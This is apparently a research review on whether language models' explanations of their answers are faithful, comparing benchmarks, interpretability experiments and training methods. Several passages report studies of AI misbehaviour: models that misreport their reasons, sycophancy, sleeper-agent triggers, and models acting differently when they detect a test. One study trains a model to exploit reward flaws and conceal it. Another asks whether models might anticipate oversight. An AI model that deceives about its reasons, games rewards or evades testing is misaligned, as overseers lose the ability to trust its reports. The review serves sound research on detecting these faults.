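The method works only if the model accepts the new fact. Zaman and Srivastava checked this by comparing the perplexity of the two explanations, which should be lower for the true one because the model should assign it a higher probability. The true explanation had lower perplexity in nearly every FactCheck pair but in fewer than half of the Analogy pairs, perhaps because the models had learned facts such as the capital of France too strongly. An explanation labelled as true may then be false for that model. Zaman and Srivastava call the Analogy results unreliable, so CC-SHAP's 0.94 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen on that task are weak evidence.

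Zaman and Srivastava also repeated three of the tasks with MEMIT, a method that changes the model's parameters. Its edits worked better than the prompt on Analogy and Object Counting and much worse on FactCheck. The filler-token score for Qwen fell to 0.50 on FactCheck, as might be expected when edits fail, but it also fell from 0.63 to 0.50 on Object Counting, where the edits had improved. They conclude that the editing method makes little difference overall, but this is hard to reconcile with the Object Counting result, where the metric that had come first lost its advantage.

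The wording of the explanations also affects the scores. Most explanations came from templates or GPT-4o, since a model's own explanation may never mention the edited fact. When Qwen wrote them, the filler-token scores were between 0.49 and 0.53, and paraphrasing became the best metric for chains of thought, scoring 0.67 on Multi-hop Reasoning. Qwen's explanations often didn't reflect the edits on Analogy and Object Counting, so many of those pairs may not have contained a true and a false explanation. But the filler-token score also fell to about 0.5 on FactCheck, where the edits had worked best.

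In their other paper, on hint tests, Zaman and Srivastava recommend adding measures that corrupt the reasoning, but the diagnosticity results give little reason to trust most of these measures when judging whether a single explanation is faithful.

Researchers can also instruct a model to decide for a known reason. Arcuschin and colleagues told Gemma 3 27B to follow particular biases, and their search found most of the hidden ones. But the search detects patterns across many decisions and doesn't test individual explanations.

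### Human labels as the standard

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, did the harder task of judging one chain of thought at a time. They collected over 1,000 chains from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on questions about logic, algebra, biology and common misconceptions. Two annotators with expertise in language-model reasoning labelled each chain faithful or unfaithful. They looked for signs that the model had chosen its answer before writing the steps, or that the steps did not connect to the question or the answer, and the most common sign was a skipped step.

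The researchers then compared the labels with the verdicts of nine detection methods and two simple baselines, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. These are three of the methods' scores on the algebra questions, multiplied by 100.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model judging the whole chain | 68 | 73 | 55 | 42 |
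| Adding mistakes | 67 | 59 | 43 | 40 |
| Early answering | 53 | 29 | 11 | 30 |
| Random guessing | 37 | 41 | 10 | 14 |

A language model acting as a judge scored highest in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. The exception was Gemini on biology, where removing steps from the reasoning scored 67 and the better of the two judges scored 43. Many of the other methods scored between 30 and 50. About a third of the chains are labeled unfaithful, so a detector that flagged every chain would score about 50 overall.

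The labels are the main problem. The annotators could not observe why a model gave its answer, so Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human ratings applies to them. They would probably accept a fluent argument for "Hohokam" that never mentions the professor. They might also reject an accurate account of a hasty method because it skips a step. Shen and colleagues report very high agreement between the annotators, but only after the two had discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they couldn't settle.

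The annotators also labelled 52% of the chains with wrong answers as unfaithful, compared with 23% of those with right answers. Models may well explain their mistakes less faithfully, but readers also find faults more easily in an argument for a wrong answer. A language model judge that reads the same text for the same faults should agree with the annotators more closely than a test that edits the text and checks whether the answer changes. The benchmark is therefore stronger evidence that language models can stand in for human readers of reasoning than that they can detect false explanations.

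Neither benchmark included the method that did best in the other. Shen and colleagues left out filler tokens, and Zaman and Srivastava left out language-model judges. It would be informative to give a judge the pairs about Rihanna without the edited fact. With only the question and the two explanations, the judge would have no way to determine which explanation was true of the model.

### Whether larger models are more faithful

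Studies of model size have reached conflicting conclusions, mostly because they measured different things.

| What the study measured | Study | Result for larger or more capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer depends on the written reasoning | Lanham and colleagues | Lower on most tasks |
| Whether explanations mention the inserted words that mattered | Siegel and colleagues | Higher within each family |
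| Whether explanations cite the facts that mattered most | Matton and colleagues | Lower, with wide uncertainty |
| Whether the reasoning admits a planted hint | Young | Little relationship |
| Whether explanations help to predict other answers | *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* | Higher within the Qwen family, mixed across families |
| Whether the model can write an edit that flips its answer | Kalyvas and colleagues | Higher |
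| Whether internal features shared by two answers support the answer | Wang and colleagues | Higher within a family |
| Several tests and CC-SHAP | Parcalabescu and Frank | No trend from 7 to 40 billion parameters |

Most of these results are compatible. A larger model can work out more answers without writing anything down, so its answers depend less on its written reasoning. It also reads more carefully and is more likely to mention that an orchestra player's suit is black and not blue, which raises its score on inserted words. And it has the language ability to rewrite a film review so that the verdict changes. None of these abilities requires the model to know more about how it works.

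Training probably explains Matton and colleagues' result more than size does, since safety training could produce GPT-4o's hidden caution in a model of any size. Hint acknowledgement also seems to vary with training, since two models of equal size had very different rates in Young's study.

A model's ability to answer without writing out its reasoning can produce both Wang and colleagues' finding and Lanham and colleagues', which seem to contradict each other because both concern the link between a chain of thought and the answer. A model that already knows that 3! is 6 will have much the same features active whether or not it writes out the multiplication. Those shared features support its answer, so it scores well on $\Delta p$. Cutting its reasoning short doesn't change its answer, so it scores badly on early answering.

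In *FaithCoT-Bench*, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash produced the most chains that were both correct and faithful, and the two smaller open models produced more unfaithful ones. These counts conflict with the paper's conclusion that unfaithful reasoning is especially widespread in stronger models. Shen and colleagues also cite lower detection scores for stronger models as evidence that these models write more deceptive reasoning. But the scores are lower partly because F1 falls when there are fewer unfaithful chains to find, which is also why random guessing scored 37 on Llama's algebra chains and only 14 on Gemini's.

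Comparing models of different sizes is also difficult because a metric may work better on some models than on others. Zaman and Srivastava measured diagnosticity, the share of pairs in which a metric favors the true explanation, for versions of Qwen2.5 with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters and found no consistent trend with size. On Object Counting, the filler-token metric's diagnosticity rose from about 66% for the smallest model to 94% for the middle one. Paraphrasing fell from 39% to 12%, so it favored the false explanation in nearly nine of ten pairs for the middle model. On FactCheck, the filler-token metric scored 83% for the base 7-billion-parameter model and 58% for its instruction-tuned version. If one of these models got a higher faithfulness score than another, the difference could come from the metric as easily as from the explanations.

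## What consistency implies about faithfulness

Most of these tests use only a model's outputs, which is why Parcalabescu and Frank regard consistency as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. They argue that a model trained to imitate human answers and explanations may produce the two through different internal processes, perhaps with separate parameters, and that its outputs could still agree. Their extreme case is a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input. They add that passing a test is always provisional, because the tester may not yet have found the edit that exposes an inconsistency. They compare the tester to a police officer who may need hours of questioning to catch out a suspect.

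### Two models with the same explanation

Suppose a bank has two models. The income model refuses anyone who earns under 30,000, and the postcode model refuses anyone who lives north of the river. Both explain every refusal with "because income is too low". In the bank's town, everyone north of the river earns under 30,000 and everyone south of it earns more.

| Income | Home | Income model | Postcode model |
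|---|---|---|---|
| 24,000 | North | Refuse | Refuse |
| 60,000 | South | Approve | Approve |
| 24,000 | South | Refuse | Approve |
| 60,000 | North | Approve | Refuse |

The explanation is true of the income model but false of the postcode model. The bank's files contain only cases like the top two rows, where the models behave identically, so a tester has to invent an applicant like those in the bottom two rows to tell them apart.

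An input of this kind exposed Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) recounts that a commission of experts had apparently verified the performance. Oskar Pfungst then had people ask questions they couldn't answer themselves, and the horse failed. It had been reading cues in the questioner's posture. Pfungst could discover this without examining the horse's brain because he found a situation in which doing arithmetic and reading posture led to different answers.

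Testing more cases helps, but it can't prove that an explanation is faithful. For any finite set of inputs, someone could build a lookup table that stores the model's answer, explanation and probabilities for each one. The table would get the same score as the model on any measure that depends only on those outputs. But an explanation that describes comparing an income with a threshold would be false of the table, because the table makes no such comparison.

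A long run of passes can still be good evidence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible 100-token inputs, far too many for any network to store. A model that keeps giving fitting answers to newly invented loan files must be computing something that varies with income. Memorised replies are a more realistic concern for public benchmarks, whose questions and explanations may be in the training data.

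How much a model's behaviour can tell us about whether an explanation is faithful also depends on what the explanation claims. "I would have approved the loan at 60,000" is a claim about what the model would do, so if two models behaved identically on every possible input, it would be true of both or of neither. But "I multiplied 1 × 2 × 3" describes internal steps. It could be true of one model and false of another that remembers that 3! is 6, even if their outputs never differed. Someone who has been refused a loan mainly needs to know what would have changed the answer, which testing is well suited to establish.

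Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, make a parallel argument about science. Even if a neural network predicts a natural phenomenon accurately and an explanation describes the network correctly, the phenomenon may not work the way the network does, because accuracy only measures whether predictions match outcomes. Scientists can take a possible mechanism from the network, but they have to support it with outside evidence, such as experiments on the phenomenon. Likewise, a self-explanation that has passed behavioural tests is a possible account of how the model decided, and experiments on the model's internal states could support or refute it.

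### How a true explanation can fail a test

The claim that consistency is necessary also needs qualifying, because a model can fail a consistency test without having given a false explanation.

Randomness is one cause of inconsistency. If a model refuses a borderline applicant on 60% of runs, two runs on the same file will disagree 48% of the time ($2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4$). Each refusal could still be due to low income if the model's strictness about income varies randomly between runs.

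A reason may also hold only near the original input. Suppose a model refuses a 30-year-old who earns 24,000 because of low income, but approves a pensioner with the same income and large savings. The explanation of the refusal was true, but it did not apply to pensioners. An explanation may also be true but incomplete. If a model refuses only applicants who have a low income and live north of the river, "because income is too low" gives a real reason, since a higher income would have led to approval, but it omits that living south of the river would have done so too.

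Zaman and Srivastava think incompleteness accounts for many failures on hint tests. In their experiments, at least 80% of the chains of thought failed because they didn't mention the hint. They then applied two other tests to these failures. When they replaced the reasoning with three dots, up to 60% of those from Llama-3.2-3B passed, because the answer changed. When they erased individual reasoning steps from that model's parameters, at least half of the chains they could test passed.

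Both tests check only whether the reasoning matters to the answer, so a false argument for "Hohokam" would pass too. Passing them therefore doesn't show that the chains were incomplete rather than false.

A mismatch shows that an explanation is false only if several conditions hold:

- The model's answers are stable, or the tester compares rates over many runs.
- The explanation implies an answer to the new question.
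- The explanation claims to cover whatever the tester changed.
- The model reads both inputs correctly and recalls the same facts each time, unlike the model that saw a dog in a picture once and missed it the next time.

Testers could tell a false explanation from an incomplete one by asking the model whether anything else affected its decision. If the answer is no but changing the postcode reverses the refusal, the model has given a false explanation rather than just an incomplete one.

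### Whether predicting behaviour is enough

Normalized Simulatability Gain is based on a different view of what an explanation is for. According to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, a faithful explanation reveals a model's criteria and is useful mainly because it helps people predict what the model will do on related inputs. The paper compares self-explanations to the simple formulas that LIME fits around one input.

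This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that faithfulness comes in degrees, since the practical question is then whether an explanation is faithful enough for its purpose.

But an explanation can predict a model's behaviour well without giving the real reason for it. Suppose income and postcode point to the same decision in 95% of the bank's files. "Income is too low" then predicts the postcode model's decisions 95% of the time, although income plays no part in any of them. If the bank expands to a city where the two agree in only 60% of files, the explanation's accuracy there drops to 60%, even though neither the model nor the explanation has changed. An explanation that cited the postcode would have predicted the decisions correctly in both places. So even someone who cares only about prediction has reason to want the true explanation, because it will still predict the model's decisions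 when conditions change.

For a tester, the useful question is how easily a false explanation could have passed. If $F$ means that the explanation is faithful, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(F \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid F)\,P(F)}{P(\text{pass} \mid F)\,P(F) + P(\text{pass} \mid \text{not } F)\,P(\text{not } F)}.$$

Suppose the tester gives the explanation a 50% chance of being faithful before the test, and faithful explanations pass 95% of the time. If unfaithful explanations pass 80% of the time, as they might on the bank's ordinary files, a pass raises that chance only to 54%. If the tester uses files that separate income from postcode, and unfaithful explanations pass just 10% of the time, a pass raises it to 90%.

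### The objection that the tests do not suit self-explanations

In their July 2026 position paper, Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing faithfulness tests are unsuitable for self-explanations. The tests rest on three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified, and language models violate all three.

The "model assumption" is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Herrewijnen and colleagues object that a language model can give different answers to the same input. The lookup table is a stronger objection because it shows that different processes can produce identical predictions even without randomness. But a test for exposing false explanations needs only the other half of the assumption, that the same process leads to the same predictions.

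Repeated runs can account for the randomness in a model's answers. Comparing the effect of a real edit with that of a trivial one can address most of the objection to the "prediction assumption", which is that small changes in wording can alter an answer.

Herrewijnen and colleagues dispute the "linearity assumption", that parts of the input contribute independently. They point out that models can still predict a sentiment after researchers remove every word that expresses one, and can answer questions that lack the necessary information. They conclude that removing parts of the input is an unreliable test. But they also note that if an explanation credits certain words and the prediction stays the same without them, the explanation doesn't reflect the real basis of the decision. The test can therefore show that an explanation is unfaithful, at least when the model doesn't have two overlapping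 reasons.

Their more general reason for doubt is that a model has no access to the process that generated its answer. Even if this is right, a model could still infer a correct explanation. For example, it might work out from general knowledge that lenders care about income, and be right that income decided this case.

People have a similar limitation. Šekrst and Geld describe a 2005 experiment in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces and the researchers then secretly swapped the pictures. Many participants didn't notice, and gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. The researchers knew these explanations were wrong because they had recorded the original choices. If models lack access to their own decisions, independent checks of their explanations become more important.

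Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to judge explanations by "actionability", meaning whether they help people make better decisions, as a complement to faithfulness. They warn that an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon", so they still need a way to measure faithfulness. Some of the uses they propose don't require a faithful explanation. A doctor can use the patient's symptoms to check a model's arguments for and against a diagnosis, however the model produced them. But an applicant who wants to challenge a refusal needs to know the actual reason for it.

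### What internal evidence can add

Experiments on internal states can test claims about the steps behind an answer. In one that Šekrst and Geld use as a benchmark, Anthropic researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An internal feature associated with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The answer "Austin" alone could not have shown whether the model had identified the state first or simply associated Dallas with Austin. But the analysis took a lot of work for one prompt, and the features came from a second network trained to imitate the model.

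Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, tested whether a model's explanation draws on the known cause of its answer. The prompts stated that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. Three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often as a result, but only 0.4–6.4% of the explanations attributed the answer to the expert. The text of the other explanations doesn't show whether the explanation process ignored the expert's opinion or used it without mentioning it.

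The main experiment had four steps:

1. Find a direction in the model's internal state that encodes which option the expert named.
2. Erase that direction at the point where the model is about to answer.
3. Measure how far the start of the explanation shifts towards what it would have been if the expert had named a different option.
4. Repeat this with control directions, including one fitted in the same way after scrambling the labels for the expert's choice.

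The directions recovered the expert's choice almost perfectly, but erasing them had very little effect. The largest effect, in Llama-3.2-3B, was 0.28% of the effect of changing the expert's opinion. This clearly exceeded the effect of a random direction with similar statistical properties, which many researchers would have accepted as a positive result. But the scrambled direction produced 61–76% of the same effect, so most of it did not depend on which option the expert named.

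Another experiment copied internal states from the answering stage into the explanation stage. This shifted the explanation by 0.194 when the states came from the original prompt and by 0.189 when they came from a prompt in which the expert named another option. The 0.194 alone would have suggested that the explanation depended on the expert's opinion.

A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, met the study's criterion on one measure, but its edit was about three to twelve times as large as the edits in the controls. Eftekharizadeh concludes that the experiments don't establish whether the explanations use the expert's opinion. This caution is justified because the main experiment edited only one position, and the expert's opinion was still available to the model in the prompt.

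Even a clear result would not have shown whether the explanations were faithful. An explanation that draws on the expert's opinion but cites only the option's merits is still misleading, while an explanation produced by a separate process could correctly state that the expert was the reason. Parcalabescu and Frank's point that answers and explanations may come from different processes is a reason to doubt explanations, but a shared process is neither necessary nor sufficient for an explanation to be true.

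The same gap affects *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, which compares where in the model each part of the input matters to the answer and to the explanation. In one of its examples, a model had to judge whether a sentence about two girls in a room with blue curtains implies that the curtains are red. The model correctly answered "no" but explained that the sentence gives no information about the curtains' colour. This explanation scored 0.74, where the maximum is 1. It would be faithful only if the model had overlooked the word "blue", and the score doesn't show whether it had.

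Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2026, avoid much of the manual work by turning internal states into text. One network describes a state in English, another tries to rebuild the state from the description, and training rewards accurate rebuilding. Šekrst and Geld object that a description can identify a state without correctly explaining what it does. In their example, a description says that a state responds to words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first claim is enough to rebuild the state, the second could be false without making the rebuilding less accurate. The Anthropic researchers' data offer some support for this objection. Removing false claims from a description also made rebuilding less accurate, more so when the claims were related to the actual text. Training did not reduce the rate of invented details.

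Even complete access to a network might not single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Many parts of this network could reproduce its behaviour perfectly on their own, and each had several valid interpretations. Two different algorithms also matched the network perfectly when the researchers intervened on its internal states. Larger networks may behave differently, but these results show that incompatible accounts of the same computation can meet standard criteria. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could settle for explanations that let them predict or control a network, which is close to the predictive view of self-explanations.

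### Models with a reason to misreport

Most of the evidence about explanations comes from tasks where the model has no obvious reason to hide anything, and it may not carry over to models that have one. When a model predicts heart disease from a patient's cholesterol, the real reason is also acceptable, so a model that only writes plausible explanations will often be right. If a model refuses loans because of religion, people would object to the real reason, so a plausible explanation would be false.

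A model might also detect that it is being tested, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports occasional signs of this. A bank's model could then decide by income during tests and by postcode in ordinary use, and even test applicants designed to separate the two factors would not reveal this. But if the model can't distinguish tests from ordinary applications, it can pass consistently only by always deciding by income, which makes its explanation true. Testers therefore need inputs that look like ordinary use.

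Detecting rare misreporting requires many test cases. If a model misreports its reason in one case in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of containing no failures. It takes about 3,000 cases without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, assuming the test detects every failure in the sample.

Internal evidence could reduce the dependence on what a model reveals. Šekrst and Geld describe an exercise in which researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward system and conceal that it was doing so. An auditing program equipped with a natural language autoencoder identified the cause without seeing the training data. The researchers could confirm the finding because they had planted the objective, but nobody can confirm a finding this way when a hidden objective arises in ordinary training.

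The same difficulty arises when researchers look for a model's unstated belief that it is being tested. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned testing less often when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, as expected. But an internal state that only tracked how artificial the text looked would have changed in the same way.

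## Training models to give consistent explanations

A developer who finds that a model's explanations don't fit its answers can use the same test in training, rewarding the model when the two agree. Suppose a bank's model rejects applicants because of their postcode but tells them their income is too low. Training could close this gap by changing either the reasons the model gives or the way it decides.

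| | Postcode changes the answer | Explanation cites the postcode | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Yes | No | 0 |
| Training changes the explanation | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Training changes the behaviour | No | No | 1 |

Pres and colleagues call the first approach self-description and the second self-alignment. Both earn the full reward, so a higher score does not show which one occurred. The bank might prefer self-alignment because it makes the lending fairer, but the model would be no better at reporting its reasons. It could still leave out the next hidden reason, as it left out the postcode.

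### Rewarding a mention only when the word mattered

Cheah and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to mention an inserted factor exactly when it had changed their answer. If $M$ is 1 when the explanation mentions the insertion and $I$ is 1 when the insertion flipped the answer, the reward is

$$r = \mathbb{1}[M = I].$$

The model wrote 16 explanations for each altered question, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely. Half of the insertions in the data changed the answer, so a model that always or never mentioned the insertion would earn an average reward of 0.5.

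The researchers trained one copy of each model on insertions of random words and another on insertions of statements of opinion, such as "My teacher believes the answer is C". The training questions came from e-SNLI and Social-IQA, a set of questions about social situations. The table gives phi-CCT, the correlation between mentions and flips, on held-out questions from these datasets and on two datasets not used in training, ComVE and StrategyQA.

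| Insertion | Model | Same datasets, before | Same datasets, after | New datasets, before | New datasets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | Llama | 0.048 | 0.536 | −0.073 | 0.070 |
| Random word | Qwen | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.069 | 0.093 |
| Opinion | Llama | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.012 | 0.246 |
| Opinion | Qwen | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.048 | 0.691 |

The abstract reports scores up to 0.691 on new tasks, but only Qwen with inserted opinions came close. With random words, both models scored near zero on the new datasets.

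Training Llama on one kind of insertion did little to improve its scores on the other. It scored 0.057 on opinions after training on random words, and 0.178 on random words after training on opinions. Cheah and colleagues describe the 0.178 as transfer from random words to opinions and take it as a hint that Llama learned a general rule about disclosure. Their results table shows the transfer in the opposite direction, which undermines that argument.

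The high scores for opinions may not require much self-knowledge. Each inserted opinion names a wrong answer, and the model has both the opinion and its own answer in its context when it writes the explanation. It could score well by mentioning the teacher whenever its answer matches the opinion, a rule that anyone could apply without access to the model.

In a separate experiment, the researchers used supervised training to teach the models to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. For Qwen, the correlation between these predictions and the true effects rose from 0.24 to 0.55 for random words and from −0.05 to 0.59 for opinions, but stayed below 0.14 on the new datasets. The paper's text and tables give conflicting results for Llama. When asked to explain their answers, the same models still wrote generic explanations, sometimes stating that the inserted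 word had no effect. Cheah and colleagues conclude that supervised training teaches models to detect an insertion's effect but not to disclose it. The training format may have contributed, since the models had practised only one-word replies.

### Checks for gaming the reward

Cheah and colleagues checked whether the model gamed the reward by writing very little to avoid mentioning the wrong word, or by copying large parts of the question to make sure it mentioned the insertion. Explanations became shorter, especially when they didn't mention the insertion. Copying did not increase noticeably when the model correctly mentioned the insertion.

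These checks don't cover explanations that contain the right word but make no sense. In one question, Remy was in a hurry to give directions and "cut to the chase", and Llama had to choose what Remy will want to do next. Inserting "tutorially" into the option Llama had chosen made it switch to the option that Remy needed to make sure the directions were accurate. After training, Llama explained that Remy would give directions without worrying about their accuracy or about organizing them "in a tutorially fashion". This explanation contradicts Llama's answer, but it earned the full reward because it contains "tutorially".

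The word search can also make an improvement look larger than it is. In another question, the word "smilingly" changed Qwen's judgement about whether a model posing as a footballer is doing a shoot. Before training, Qwen explained that the second sentence "introduces the idea of smiling", which the first doesn't confirm. The program did not count this as a mention of the word. After training on opinions, Qwen gave nearly the same explanation but quoted "smilingly", and the program counted it. Some of the measured gain may come from quoting words exactly.

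Training may also have changed the model's answers. Only the explanations earned rewards, but the same parameters produce both. Cheah and colleagues determined which insertions flipped the answer once, before training, and did not update these labels. They acknowledge that the gains may partly reflect answers shifting towards the old labels, but they did not measure the shift. They also describe the evaluation inconsistently, comparing explanations with the trained model's answers in one place and with the original model's in another. If the second description is correct, a high score would not show that the trained model explains its own current answers.

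### Training with a predictor

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded reasoning that helps another model to predict behaviour. For planted cues, the method has four steps:

1. The model answers a question that contains a cue, such as a professor's opinion, and the same question without it.
2. A second language model, the simulator, reads the first question with the model's reasoning and answer, and predicts the answer to the second.
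3. If the prediction is wrong, an untrained copy of the model rewrites the reasoning until the simulator gets it right, with up to ten attempts.
4. Training makes the successful reasoning more likely and the failed reasoning less likely.

They measured success with the G-mean,

$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{TPR} \times (1 - \text{FPR})},$$

where TPR is the share of cue-driven answers that the simulator detects and FPR is the share of other answers that it wrongly attributes to the cue. A model that always confessed to following the cue would have an FPR of 1 and a G-mean of 0.

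Training raised the G-mean of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b by 31 to 48 points across four datasets. On entailment questions, the simulator's detection rate rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Describing the test in Qwen3-235B's prompt raised its G-mean by 11 points, while training raised it by 36. The improvement also carried over to new subjects. After training on cues in MMLU questions, the smaller gpt-oss-20b improved from 0.25 to 0.72 on medical exam questions.

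The method worked less well on cues that argue against an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. Training on these cues raised Qwen3-235B's G-mean on new questions only from 53% to 57%, although the model fitted its training examples perfectly. The method also had little effect on ordinary related questions without cues, raising the simulator's accuracy by about 2 points. Hase and Potts found no transfer between training on cues and training on these ordinary questions.

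To find out whether the reasoning or the answers had changed, they ran a second simulator that saw the answers but not the reasoning. On questions with cues, this simulator's score stayed flat, so the improvement came from the reasoning. On ordinary questions, its score rose on two of the four datasets, so the answers themselves had become easier to predict there.

This control is valuable, but it could miss a change in how often the model follows a cue, because G-mean scores cue-driven answers and other answers separately. Training could cause such a change because it gives extra weight to cases where the simulator predicts correctly only with the reasoning. The cue changed the answer in most of these cases, so the extra weight rewards the model for following the cue as well as for admitting its influence. Hase and Potts found that a weight of 5 kept the rate of cue-following roughly constant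 for large enough models, but that higher weights could increase it.

In one example, a user asks whether she was wrong to eat the doughnut her husband was saving, and adds that she thinks she wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed with her, saying the offence was minor. After training, it argued that most people would call it wrong, then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." The simulator can now predict that the model would have answered differently without her opinion. But the model conditions its answer on this reasoning, so training also changed how it reaches the answer. The example therefore doesn't show that the model learned to describe how it had reached its answers before.

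### Preferring explanations that rely on the same words

Admoni and colleagues ranked five explanations of each answer by the agreement between the words that influence the answer and those that influence the explanation. They then trained the model to prefer the highest-ranked explanation over the lowest. They tested three combinations: the original model answering and explaining, the original answering and the trained model explaining, and the trained model doing both. The table gives average rank correlations on ECQA for the two Llama models and the two attribution methods, LIME and LIG.

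| Model and method | Original answers and explains | Original answers, trained explains | Trained answers and explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, LIME | 0.182 | 0.202 | 0.206 |
| 8B, LIG | 0.425 | 0.427 | 0.437 |
| 3B, LIME | 0.225 | 0.227 | 0.247 |
| 3B, LIG | 0.367 | 0.372 | 0.419 |

In the first row, most of the gain appears while the original model still gives the answers, so that part comes from the explanations. In the other three rows, about 90% of the gain appears only when the trained model also answers. Training seems to have changed which words influenced those answers. Accuracy on ECQA changed by at most 1.5%, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed this effect.

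The gains did not carry over from one attribution method to the other. After training on LIG rankings, the larger model's LIME score on ECQA stayed at 0.177. Admoni and colleagues argue that the model was not exploiting quirks of one method, because cosine similarity also improved even though they trained the model only on rank correlation. But they calculated both measures from the same word contributions, so a quirk in those contributions could raise both.

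Supervised training on only the highest-ranked explanations lowered the larger model's score from 0.182 to 0.107. The researchers conclude that training must include the worst explanations as well as the best. For Qwen2.5-7B, the score of the worst explanation barely changed (0.1083 to 0.1087) and the median fell from 0.242 to 0.232. These results are weak support for their claim that the method works across model families. Three human raters found the explanations about equally plausible before and after training (2.92 and 2.88 out of 3).

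### Teaching a copy to report on the original

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, removed the ambiguity by keeping the model under study fixed and training a copy of it to explain the original. The original's behaviour cannot drift, so any improvement must come from the explanations. The correct explanations came from experiments on the original:

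- For input ablation, the copy predicted whether the original's answer would change without a hint such as "Hint: A", and to what.
- For activation patching, it predicted how the original's output would change if researchers replaced part of its internal state with the state from another sentence.
- For feature descriptions, it described what kind of text activates a given internal feature.

The table shows how often the predictions about Qwen3-8B were completely correct.

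| Explainer | Removing a hint | Patching internal states |
|---|---|---|
| Trained copy of Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Trained Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 8.9% | 5.0% |

Li and colleagues attribute the advantage over Llama to privileged access, meaning that a model can use its own internals to explain itself better than another model can. For hints, a copy of Qwen can succeed more simply by answering the question while ignoring the hint, because its answer will probably match the original's. This gives the copy useful knowledge of how the original behaves without requiring it to observe how the hint worked.

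The results for feature descriptions also suggest that being similar to the explained model matters more than being the same model. A language model scored descriptions of Llama-3.1-8B's features out of 100. Those from a copy of Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2, and those from the older Llama-3-8B scored 77.0. Qwen3-8B's scored 70.3. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B's scored 63.9, or 74.1 with a layer trained to translate between the two models' internal states.

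Each of the copy's predictions has a fixed form and covers one specified intervention, so they don't tell a loan applicant which of many facts decided the case. They are also not quite self-explanations, because the trained copy may answer differently from the original. Li and colleagues recommend checking the predictions against direct experiments when the stakes are high.

### The case for and against optimising consistency

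Pres and colleagues argue that ordinary training scores each output alone, so it misses faults that appear only across related inputs. For example, a flattering model's replies to two users with opposite opinions may each look reasonable until someone compares them. They also argue that judging whether two answers are consistent is often easier than writing a correct one, so language models could supply much of the training signal.

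They acknowledge that consistency alone has trivial solutions. A bank's model that refused everyone would treat all postcodes alike, and "we refuse all applications" would be a true explanation. They therefore propose combining consistency with an ordinary training objective $\mathcal{L}$ that rewards useful answers:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\phi].$$

Here $\phi$ is the consistency score and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Too much weight could make a model rigid where it should adapt to context. Pres and colleagues consider the size of this effect an open question, but think some loss of accuracy would be acceptable if it let people audit the model's behaviour.

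They also consider the objection that training on many kinds of consistency could encourage a model to form a stable representation of itself, which it might use to recognize and anticipate oversight. They reply that a model trained to describe itself accurately might report a deceptive intention. This would require honesty about harmless insertions to carry over to secrets, and the weak transfer between random words and opinions gives little reason to rely on that.

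*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) presents evidence that consistency training can reinforce a model's existing faults. Africa and Mani fine-tuned open models to have one of four faults, then applied seven consistency training methods. These methods train agreement among a model's outputs or internal states, not between its explanations and answers.

| Fault | Share of runs in which consistency training reduced it |
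|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour after narrow training) | 72% |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | 63% |
| Reliance on a spurious pattern | 50% |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) | 25% |

One method trains a model to give the same answer whether or not the prompt contains a biasing cue. It cut reward hacking by an average of 48.5 percentage points but raised sycophancy by 10. Africa and Mani point out that the model's own answers serve as the training targets. If those answers are already sycophantic, training the model to match them spreads the sycophancy. In earlier studies that started from ordinary models, such training reduced sycophancy.

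The evidence is less clear about why the other faults declined. Training a model on its own answers, without selecting for consistency, reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs, so consistency may not have caused the improvement. Sycophancy increased mainly in base models, by an average of 19.8 points for the base Llama models and almost nothing for their instruction-tuned versions. The researchers planted all four faults, and naturally occurring ones may respond differently.

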